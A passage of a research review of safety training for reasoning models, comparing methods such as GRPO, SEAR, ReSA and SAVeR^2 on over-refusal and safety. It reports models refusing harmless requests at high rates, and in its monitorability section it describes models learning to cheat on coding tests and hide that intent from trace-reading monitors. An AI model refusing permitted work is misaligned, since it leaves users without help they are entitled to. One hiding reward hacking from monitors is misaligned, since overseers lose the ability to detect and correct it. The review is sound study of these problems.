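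$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x}^{(i)},y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

The researchers averaged this score over three versions of the template and selected up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless prompt containing those tokens, such as a question about defending a system instead of attacking it. For SFT, the researchers added 627 of these prompts to 1,000 harmful ones from STAR-1, with answers by DeepSeek-R1. For GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, they combined 220 harmless prompts with 400 harmful ones. GPT-4o supplied the reward, giving high scores to refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.

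To reduce reliance on the template, they also trained the model to give the same safe response when it could not attend to the markers.

The table gives results for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Over-refusal is the average refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts each from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject, counting anything short of a full answer as a refusal. Safety is the average defence rate on three sets of harmful prompts, and the last column shows how many points it falls without the template.

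| Training | Over-refusal | Safety | Points lost without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 46.4% | 1.2 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 90.7% | 15.4 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 69.0% | 96.7% | 9.0 |
| SFT | 48.7% | 90.2% | 12.8 |
| SFT + harmless prompts | 28.0% | 85.9% | 14.4 |
| SFT + harmless prompts and template training | 33.7% | 86.1% | 3.6 |
| PPO | 79.3% | 98.2% | 17.4 |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 99.9% | 6.5 |
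| GRPO + harmless prompts | 28.7% | 98.4% | 12.9 |
| GRPO + harmless prompts and template training | 31.0% | 97.1% | 3.6 |
| TARS | 12.3% | 79.0% | 15.2 |

Plain GRPO led to much more over-refusal than plain SFT. Adding harmless prompts to the training data lowered both rates to about 28%. Template training made the models less dependent on the markers but did not reduce over-refusal further. TARS, which also trains on harmless prompts, had the lowest over-refusal rate but was the least safe of the trained models.

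Average over-refusal was lower after GRPO than after SFT on some models. It was 42.3% after GRPO and 45.0% after SFT on the 14-billion-parameter model, and 34.0% and 43.0% on Qwen3-4B. Each average is based on 300 harmless prompts and has a margin of error of up to about six points. Random variation between training runs seems smaller, since three SFT runs on Qwen3-1.7B gave averages between 33.7% and 34.7%.

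Choosing words by score explains only part of the improvement. When Liu, Sun and colleagues picked words from the harmful prompts at random, SFT gave an over-refusal rate of 35.3%, 13 points below plain SFT. But the safety rate was 80.2%, compared with 85.9% for words chosen by score.

During GRPO, over-refusal rose for about 100 steps while the reward climbed close to its maximum. After that, most outputs in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned little more. A reward that a model can maximise by refusing does not train it to stop refusing harmless requests.

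### SEAR: competing rewards for the trace and the answer

Kim and Kumar addressed over-refusal by changing what RL rewards in the trace. They argue that safety-trained models often use their traces as a "rubber stamp" for a decision they have already made. To test this, they gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and scored the traces and answers with OpenAI's moderation tool. Most traces contained little harmful content. When a trace became harmful, the answer usually did too.

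SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning) is meant to teach a model to think through the harmful reading of an ambiguous request and then decide whether that reading is right. In mathematics, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. SEAR trains the model to do something similar with unsafe ideas.

A single reward for the whole output discourages such exploration. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a harmful prompt. Four traces explore how the request could be carried out, and two of these end in unsafe answers. The other four avoid the subject and end in safe answers. If safe answers earn 1 and unsafe ones earn 0, GRPO gives each safe output an advantage of 0.58 and each unsafe one −1.73. The average advantage is −0.58 for the exploring traces and +0.58 for the others. Training therefore makes the model less likely to explore at all, even though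 half of the exploring traces led to safe answers.

SEAR scores the trace $z$ and the answer $y$ separately. If $m(\cdot)$ is the moderation tool's highest harm score, the reward for token $k$ on a harmful prompt is

$$r_k = \begin{cases}\min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big) & \text{token in the trace}\\ 1-m(y) & \text{token in the answer}\end{cases}$$

The model receives a higher reward for a somewhat harmful trace and for a safe answer. The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the trace more harmful than that. On a harmless prompt, every token receives the same helpfulness reward, which averages a reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the response is a refusal.

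GRPO then calculates separate advantages for the trace and the answer. In the example, if the exploring traces earn 0.3 each and the others earn 0, the exploring traces each have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. The unsafe answers still have an advantage of −1.73, so training encourages exploration and discourages unsafe endings at the same time.

Kim and Kumar first applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output. The answers soon became safe, after which the model could raise its reward only by making its traces more harmful. The traces for harmless prompts also became more harmful, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then excluded outputs with fully safe answers from training. This made the traces less harmful, because the model was learning almost entirely from the safety of the answers. Only separate rewards for the trace and the answer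 produced both harmful exploration and safe answers.

### Comparison with TARS

Kim and Kumar trained SEAR-1.5B from the warm-started TARS model of the same size, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in TARS's main recipe. A tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench. They trained four models and averaged their parameters, and did the same for the versions with other rewards.

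Safety $s$ is the average defence rate against two attacks on HarmBench prompts. Compliance $c$ is the share of harmless prompts answered, averaged over XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress. The harmless prompts in Fortress concern subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The combined score is $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1.5B, reward for the answer only (TARS's method) | 0.892 |
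| 1.5B, both rewards summed over the whole output | 0.910 |
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| TARS 7B | 0.909 |

SEAR-1.5B therefore scored higher than TARS's method at the same size and slightly higher than the much larger TARS model. Kim and Kumar report that SEAR-1.5B refused harmless requests less often than TARS 7B. However, the combined score favours uneven results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance scores 0.906, while one with 90% on both scores 0.900. A gap of 0.02 may therefore partly reflect how a model divides its errors between safety and compliance.

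The same-size comparison supports the claim that separate rewards improve the trade-off, because the prompts, starting model and helpfulness reward were the same. The evidence that exploration causes the improvement is weaker. Kim and Kumar's example trace for SEAR concerns a plainly harmful request about blackmail, so it does not show the model working out that an ambiguous request is harmless.

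They also tested whether SEAR could recover after another model wrote a harmful start to its trace. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained with TARS's reward, 0.894 for the one trained with the summed reward and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. The moderation tool that gave these scores also supplied the training reward, which may have helped all three RL models.

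An SFT model trained on traces with the same structure was less resistant to jailbreaks than SEAR, even though Kim and Kumar used the same prompts and starting model and tried several learning rates. An uncensored model wrote the harmful opening of each trace, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued it towards a safe answer. Because the traces came from other models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL.

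SEAR has a drawback for open models, whose users can read the trace. In the blackmail example, the model plans the threats in its trace before refusing.

### Over-refusal rates across studies

The table lists individual results with the judge and the share of harmless prompts in the safety training data. Rates are percentages of harmless prompts refused. A dash under "Judge" means the paper does not name a judge alongside the result.

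| Study | Model | Training | Benchmark | Judge | Harmless share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | distilled Qwen 7B | SFT, STAR-1 | XSTest | – | 0% | 1.6 | 36.4 |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | distilled Qwen 7B | SFT, SafePath | XSTest | – | 0% | 1.6 | 41.2 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | distilled Qwen 7B | SFT | XSTest, 100 prompts | anything short of a full answer | 0% | 0 | 56 |
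| Liu, Sun and colleagues | distilled Qwen 7B | SFT | XSTest, 100 prompts | anything short of a full answer | 39% | 0 | 34 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | distilled Qwen 7B | GRPO | XSTest, 100 prompts | anything short of a full answer | 0% | 0 | 70 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | distilled Qwen 7B | GRPO | XSTest, 100 prompts | anything short of a full answer | 35% | 0 | 24 |
| Wu and colleagues | distilled Qwen 14B | SFT, RealSafe-R1 | XSTest | GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 10.4 | 18.8 |
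| Wu and colleagues | distilled Qwen 14B | SFT, STAR-S | XSTest | GPT-4.1-mini | at least 17% | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | distilled Llama 8B | SFT, STAR-1 | XSTest | – | 0% | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | distilled Llama 8B | SFT, ThinkSafe | XSTest | – | about 55% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | SFT, Alpaca | OR-Bench, hard | refusal phrases | about 99% | 16.8 | 99.9 |
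| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | RL, matched prompts | OR-Bench, hard | refusal phrases | about 50% | 16.8 | 57.1 |

Comparisons between studies are unreliable because of the different judges, but several studies vary the training while keeping the judge fixed.

The share of harmless prompts in the training data does not by itself reliably predict how often a model will refuse harmless requests. About 99% of the examples in Xue and colleagues' Alpaca runs were harmless, yet the models refused nearly all of OR-Bench's hard prompts. How closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones seems to matter more. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* found that SafeChain, half of whose harmless prompts are phrased as jailbreaks, made models refuse fewer harmless requests, while Reasoning-to-Defend, which uses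 everyday instructions, made them refuse substantially more. Reasoning-to-Defend also protected the models much better, which may account for part of the difference.

### RL or the harmless prompts

RL by itself does not explain the low over-refusal rates of methods such as TARS. In *DeShortcut-Align*, the 7-billion-parameter model over-refused more after GRPO without harmless prompts than after SFT, and adding harmless prompts to GRPO made the two rates almost the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' distilled Llama model refused 25.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts after plain GRPO, twice the rate with STAR-1, though it was about equally safe with either method.

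The paper's own method, Beacon, reduced that rate to 0.4%. It uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts and applies the KL penalty only to the harmless ones, so the model stays close to its original behaviour on those but can change freely on harmful prompts. Beacon also adds an SFT loss on safe example responses, so it is not a test of RL alone.

SFT can reach similar rates. In the same study, ThinkSafe's models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. But *ThinkSafe* also reports that Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of them after SFT on direct refusals. Adding harmless examples to the training data does not always solve the problem. *STAR-1* reports only a modest improvement from adding 915 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones.

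RL with too few harmless prompts can also increase over-refusal in large models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety RL stage with one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones. Relative to the SFT model, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%.

Two results suggest the opposite. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against automated attacks, reports that harmless examples were unnecessary during GRPO but critical in the SFT that followed. Its GRPO stage produced only sporadic refusals of disguised requests, so there may have been little refusal to spread to harmless ones. Jin and colleagues' very short RL run on harmful prompts alone also did not increase over-refusal.

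Harmless prompts help in RL only if the reward favours answering them. The reward does not need to measure how helpful the answers are, since a simple penalty for refusals was enough for AlphaAlign-Zero.

RL may provide more safety at a given rate of over-refusal. In *DeShortcut-Align*, SFT and GRPO both gave over-refusal rates of about 28% when the training data included harmless prompts, but the safety rate was 85.9% with SFT and 98.4% with GRPO. The TARS study also found a better trade-off with RL, using the same prompts for both methods. The *DeShortcut-Align* comparison is less even, because the harmful prompts for SFT came from STAR-1, while those for GRPO came partly from a collection of jailbreaks. The GRPO model may therefore have resisted disguised requests better simply because it was trained on them.

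## 2025 to 2026: judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Researchers disagree about whether safety training should make the reasoning trace safe as well as the answer. TARS gives its reward models only the answer, and SEAR even rewards mildly harmful traces. Other methods train the model to keep its trace harmless, which may make the trace a less accurate record of how the model decides.

A trace's safety matters most when users can read it, as they can with open models and some chat services. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (2026) reports that harmful content can persist in traces even when the answers look safe, and that existing safety methods have not solved this.

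### Drafting an answer and then checking it

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts harmful material in the trace and uses it to detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak can disguise what the user wants, but an answer to it usually reveals the harm. For example, a request to play a bomb designer looks like fiction until the model starts to describe the bomb. The method, ReSA, therefore trains the model to draft an answer in its trace, check the draft against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse.

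Each of the 80,426 training traces starts with a one- to five-sentence summary of the intended answer, followed by an analysis of which policy the summary breaks or why it breaks none. For harmful requests, an uncensored model wrote the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. Harmless requests make up 56% of the data, and most imitate the wording of jailbreaks. For 524 requests about self-harm, the final answer offers support instead of a bare refusal.

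Cao and colleagues trained two ordinary chat models. The table first gives the share of responses to harmful requests that the HarmBench classifier judged safe, averaged over plain StrongREJECT prompts and seven attacks. The next two columns give the share of harmless requests the models answered, on XSTest and on prompts that imitate jailbreaks, respectively. The RL version is described below.

| Model | Training | Safe responses | XSTest | Imitation jailbreaks | MATH-500 |
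|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.3% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReSA, SFT | 95.8% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReSA, RL | 99.6% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 53.0% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ReSA, SFT | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ReSA, RL | 99.3% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 75.4% |

SFT made both models much safer without increasing over-refusal on XSTest. Scores on MATH-500, HumanEval and MMLU all fell by one to three points, which suggests a small loss of ability.

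The harmful draft probably accounts for only part of the safety gain. Cao and colleagues also trained a model with their own version of deliberative alignment, which doesn't use such a draft. That model responded safely to two sets of attacks about 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the ReSA model. The two models answered harmless requests about equally often.

The drafts also contain harmful content that the answers leave out. For plain harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's drafts scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 is harmless, while its answers scored 0.98. A company that runs the model can delete the drafts before users see them, as Cao and colleagues suggest, but this does not help when people download the model and run it themselves.

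Their other remedy is RL. On harmful prompts, Llama Guard judges the draft and the answer separately, and each verdict makes up 45% of the reward. The drafts' average score across plain requests and three attacks rose from 0.79 after SFT to 0.995 after RL.

This success weakens the original argument for drafting. If the draft is harmless, the check has no harm to find, so the model must recognise the user's intent before or during drafting. The RL models still resisted attacks better than the SFT models, but the Qwen model also refused 11% of the harmless prompts that imitate jailbreaks.

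### Replacing the step where a trace turns to compliance

*Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* introduces Intervened Preference Optimization (IPO), which aims to keep harmful content out of the trace altogether. The paper reports that simply rewarding safe traces did not work well, because a model's responses to the same prompt were so alike that it could learn little from the reward.

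The developers then found that a few critical steps, which they call safety triggers, often set a trace on a safe course. Steps that signal willingness to comply strongly predict that unsafe text will follow. Replacing such a step with a safety trigger reliably makes the rest of the trace safer.

IPO turns these findings into training data. Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank, and the model reasons, "I should make it convincing." IPO replaces that sentence with one in which the model recognises the fraud, and the trace continues from there. Preference training on the original and corrected versions then makes the corrected one more probable relative to the original.

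Pairs that share an opening focus the training on the turn. Let $h$ be the shared opening, $z^+$ the safe continuation and $z^-$ the unsafe one. Losses such as DPO's depend on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two outputs, and the opening cancels out of that difference:

$$\log\pi_\theta(h z^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(h z^-\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(z^+\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(z^-\mid x,h)$$

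GRPO with a single reward cannot isolate the turn in this way. SafePath also relies on a safety trigger, but it always puts the same phrase at the start of the trace and has no rejected version to compare it with.

IPO reduced harmfulness in traces and answers by more than 30% relative to the SFT and RL baselines across jailbreak and other adversarial tests, and it preserved performance on reasoning tasks. The reduction is relative, so a harmful rate of 10% would fall below 7%.

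### Separate rewards for the trace and the answer

In *SAVeR$^2$*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine a warm start with RL that scores the trace directly. They trained DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the full 671-billion-parameter R1. The warm start uses 100 prompts from STAR-1, with traces that identify the harmful intent and answers that refuse and suggest something safer. They then use GRPO to train the model on harmful requests mixed with mathematics, code and general reasoning problems.

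For a harmful request, the reward is the sum of four scores from GPT-4o, each between 0 and 1:

- The trace earns half a point for identifying all the main risks and half for avoiding harmful detail, including speculation about materials or techniques.
- The harmlessness score is meant to cover both trace and answer, although the published grading prompt shows GPT-4o only the answer.
- The consistency score measures whether the answer follows from the trace.
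- The usefulness score rewards constructive advice alongside the refusal.

If two outputs both refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but one lists the ingredients in its reasoning trace, a reward based only on the answer scores them equally. Here, the output that lists the ingredients loses half a point, so GRPO can favour the other.

These rewards depend on a language model's judgement, although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable. To make that judgement more accurate, they had another model write guidelines for each prompt, listing, for example, the risks that a good trace should mention. This lowered GPT-4o's average error against human scores from 0.16 to 0.10.

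The table includes results on Beyond Safe Answers (BSA), a benchmark that scores traces and answers separately. It tests whether the trace shows real awareness of the risk, so a trace that overlooks a danger can fail even if it contains nothing harmful. The GRPO rows show models trained with a single score for the safety of the response. Capability is the average over AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU. All figures are percentages.

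| Distilled model | Training | WildJailbreak, safe | BSA, safe answers | BSA, sound traces | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | None | 56.0 | 51.0 | 11.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | STAR-1 | 85.6 | 91.6 | 29.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 93.2 | 93.0 | 26.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | SAVeR$^2$ | 98.0 | 95.8 | 30.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 7B | None | 53.2 | 71.8 | 24.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 7B | STAR-1 | 89.6 | 93.5 | 45.4 | 61.5 |
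| Qwen 7B | GRPO | 99.2 | 98.8 | 27.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 7B | SAVeR$^2$ | 98.4 | 98.9 | 77.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 14B | None | 56.0 | 85.1 | 38.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 14B | STAR-1 | 92.8 | 97.3 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 14B | GRPO | 95.2 | 99.9 | 40.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 14B | SAVeR$^2$ | 100.0 | 99.8 | 76.3 | 73.8 |

On BSA, plain GRPO made the answers of the two larger models as safe as SAVeR$^2$ did, but it hardly improved their reasoning traces. RL can therefore teach a model to refuse without teaching it to explain the danger. SAVeR$^2$ did better on traces partly because its reward includes points from GPT-4o for naming the risks. The smallest model gained little from this reward.

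Scoring the trace also made the 7-billion-parameter model's responses safer. Without the trace score, its safety rate on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 89.6%. Leaving out the harmlessness score lowered the rate much more, to 66.4%.

### Protecting reasoning from the safety updates

SAVeR$^2$ also adjusts the safety updates so that they interfere less with reasoning. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss. If their dot product is negative, a small step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

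$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if the safety gradient is $g_s = (3,-1)$ and the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (0,2)$, their dot product is −2 and the corrected safety gradient is $(3,0)$. The safety update keeps its first component and no longer opposes the reasoning gradient.

Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, these corrected updates cannot reduce reasoning performance on the problems used to calculate $g_r$. At each step, they choose the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the correction removes less of that gradient. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the problems most at risk from the safety update in that step.

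Average capability stayed within 1.5 points of the starting model at all three sizes, but some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of LiveCodeBench's 166 problems, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. Without the gradient correction, the 7-billion-parameter model lost a further 2.5 points on MATH-500 and solved two fewer LiveCodeBench problems. The correction seems to help, but it does not eliminate the safety tax, although Sun and colleagues claim it does.

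### Over-refusal, warm start and scale

When SAVeR$^2$'s safety scores are highest, it also refuses many harmless requests. The table shows what percentage of harmless requests the 7-billion-parameter model refused on three benchmarks, and its average safety rate on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 8 | 51.7 |
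| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR$^2$ | 42 | 36 | 65 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR$^2$ with harmless prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 96.1 |

The safety figures for the version trained without harmless prompts match the paper's main results exactly, so the model behind those results refused 42% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The version trained with harmless prompts refused fewer harmless requests than the STAR-1 model and was slightly safer. On harmless prompts, its reward favours traces that consider safety and conclude that the request is acceptable. Its training prompts came from FalseReject, but it refused 39% of that benchmark's test questions.

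Sun and colleagues tested the warm start by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without it. After 20 steps of RL, the average reward was 0.75 with the warm start and 0.42 without. After 100 steps, the figures were 0.89 and 0.72. The warm start speeds up training, but these training rewards do not measure how much safer the finished model is.

Results from the smallest model may also overstate the benefit. The warm start alone raised that model's WildJailbreak safety rate from 56.0% to 86.8%, but it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's rate only from 56.0% to 58.8%. The larger gain is hard to explain because the warm start was a single update (one pass through 100 examples in batches of 128) with a learning rate of only $10^{-6}$.

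Training the full R1 took 15,000 prompts and 1,024 processors. R1's share of safe answers on BSA rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its share of sound traces rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.0% and 48.9% on the same two measures. MMLU was the only capability test in that comparison, and R1's score on it fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The method therefore works on a very large model, but its effect on that model's mathematics, code and over-refusal is unclear.

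### The case against rewarding the trace

Developers also read traces to find misbehaviour that a model's answers and actions do not reveal. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. RL that rewards only the outcome does not reward a model for leaving such plans out.

A reward for the trace can change that. Suppose a coding model passes its tests 40% of the time when it works honestly and always passes when it cheats. Passing earns 1 point, and a trace that mentions cheating loses 1. Honest work then earns 0.4 on average, open cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours unmentioned cheating. Similarly, in experiments at OpenAI, training models to avoid thoughts of cheating in their traces did not eliminate the misbehaviour and could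 teach them to hide their intent.

Traces about safety may be especially prone to this. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard problems because it uses the trace as working memory. It doesn't need to do so to refuse a plainly harmful request. In SafeChain's experiments, a distilled model refused almost every time when its trace was empty. The text about safety therefore doesn't have to match how the model reached its decision.

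SAVeR$^2$'s consistency score does not remove the problem, because GPT-4o can check whether the trace and the answer agree but not whether the reasoning caused the answer. A model whose refusal was fixed before it wrote the trace could still produce suitable reasons and get the maximum consistency score.

Traces are incomplete even without this pressure. Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether their traces mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. A harmless-looking trace is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, whether or not its developer rewarded the trace.

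Korbak and colleagues do not rule out training the trace. They consider it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of this training would make models substantially safer, and they suggest that a large safety gain could justify a small loss in what monitors can detect. They make no recommendation on showing traces to users, because doing so might create legal and reputational pressure on developers to make the traces look safe.

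The case for training traces to be harmless depends on who reads them. A company that hides traces from users gains less from this training and has more to lose if its monitors stop working. The developer of an open model cannot hide the traces or monitor most of the model's use, so it has a stronger reason to train them.

### OpenAI's policy and accidental grading

OpenAI describes deliberative alignment as a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision, in which SFT supervises the trace. Its article does not specify whether the reward model is given the trace during RL. The description suggests that the reward model scored only the outcome, which would also fit OpenAI's later policy of not grading traces during RL. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says it expects that enough pressure on traces would make them less useful for monitoring.

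The company wrote that post after discovering that it had accidentally given traces to some of its graders. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the outputs in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the RL episodes for three Claude models.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, largely agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised. It still worries about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one trace in a thousand and the grader marked those traces down, the model might learn to stop mentioning it without any change in OpenAI's general measure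 of monitorability.

SAVeR$^2$ puts far more pressure on the trace than these accidents did, because GPT-4o scores the trace on every harmful prompt and again when it judges consistency. Sun and colleagues do not test whether the resulting traces still show how the model decides.

### Fine-tuning also shapes the trace

Trace fine-tuning never penalises a model for revealing a bad intention, so it creates no direct incentive to hide one. The model copies examples in which the reasoning and the answer agree, but it may learn reassuring safety reasoning as a style, regardless of what produces its answers. A commenter on the Redwood review raises this possibility but guesses that it matters little if the SFT comes before RL. Redwood adds that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit misleading traces from it.

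Filtering a model's own outputs before SFT acts much like a yes-or-no reward, so filtering on the trace rewards traces that look safe. Deliberative alignment filters its examples in a single round, which gives the model little chance to adapt to the filter, while methods such as STAR-S repeat the process and give it more chances.

Hiding the trace from the reward model does not remove all pressure on it either, because the same parameters produce the trace and the answer. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two RL runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite instructions not to. The traces matched the models' behaviour in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. The penalty also applies to the trace, so it may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's innocent text while the behaviour changed.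 Two runs are weak evidence, but many safety RL methods use the same penalty.

One way to measure these effects is to alter a trace and see whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues recommend this test for monitorability in general. Running it on the same model before safety training, after fine-tuning on traces, and after RL with and without a trace reward would show which of these training methods weaken the link between reasoning and answer.

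## 2025 to 2026: the safety recipes companies disclose

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models. The companies behind the largest reasoning models usually combine SFT and RL, but they publish far more about the finished models' scores than about their training. OpenAI published the two clearest accounts in August 2025. In both recipes, OpenAI started with SFT on traces that cite a safety policy, then used RL and computed the reward without using the trace.

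### What developers report about training and results

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two reasoning models that anyone can download. OpenAI trained them for safety with deliberative alignment, the method it introduced with o1. For GPT-5, it changed the method so that the model aims for the most helpful answer the safety policy allows, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025).

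OpenAI's later documents are less specific about training. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* lists improvements ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of outputs during RL. OpenAI found that Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and made fewer needless refusals. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and credits "new training techniques" for the improvement.

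Google (2026) states that it uses both SFT and RL to align its models with its content-safety policies. This does not reveal whether the SFT examples contain reasoning about safety. Amazon describes its Nova models similarly in *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* (Amazon Science), naming SFT and RLHF.

Anthropic publishes extensive safety results in its system cards. For Claude Opus 5, it reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. On cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's graders saw the reasoning traces of three Claude models, which the company treated as a mistake. This suggests that it normally keeps traces out of the reward calculation.

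The table compares the models on the same questions. A dash means the answer is unclear from the statements discussed here. The Beam figures come from its technical report, which compares the model before and after safety RL.

| Model | Safety traces in SFT | Safety reward in RL | Reward reads the trace | Harmlessness | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | yes, citing a policy | yes | no | 66% to 97% of responses safe, by size and category | not disclosed |
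| GPT-5 Thinking (OpenAI, 2025) | yes, citing a policy | yes, multiplied by helpfulness | no | reviewers rated 90% of responses safe | helpfulness scores, but no refusal rate |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | – | – | – | refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks | fewer needless refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | – | – | – | high rate of harmless responses | among the lowest of recent models |
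| Gemini (Google, 2026) | SFT, content of examples not stated | yes | – | – | – |
| Nova (Amazon) | SFT, content of examples not stated | yes, through RLHF | – | – | – |
| Beam (2026) | – | yes | – | refusal of harmful requests rose 8.3% after RL | compliance with harmless requests fell 10.5% after RL |

Only the two OpenAI recipes from 2025 have answers to all of the first three questions. DeepSeek-R1 remains the main large-scale example of relying on a harmlessness reward, with no safety traces described.

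### The trouble with judging intent

Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues use two prompts about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, to show how this can fail. Both prompts ask for the same details, including the electrical current, battery and wire length.

The first prompt reads like an engineering exercise. In its trace, o3 treats the prompt as a technical calculation, then answers with a full parts list. The second prompt begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 reasons that the user wants instructions for an incendiary device, cites the policy on weapons, and refuses in one sentence. The wording changed the response, although the information would be equally dangerous in both cases.

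GPT-5 withheld the numbers in response to the first prompt. It referred the user to the fire-safety standards for pyrotechnics and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

Requests like this are called dual-use because the same answer can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A developer who trains only for refusal has to either block many students and professionals or give dangerous details to anyone who asks politely. OpenAI therefore switched from judging the user's intent to judging the content of the answer.

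It also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse anything close to a request for advice or instructions. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure. Intent still matters in extreme cases, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

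### Fine-tuning on three kinds of response

The SFT stage follows deliberative alignment, except for the instruction the model receives when it writes the training examples. The model chooses among a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives, instead of between compliance and refusal.

In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. In the trace, this is classified as a request for highly actionable instructions for theft. The answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

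### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

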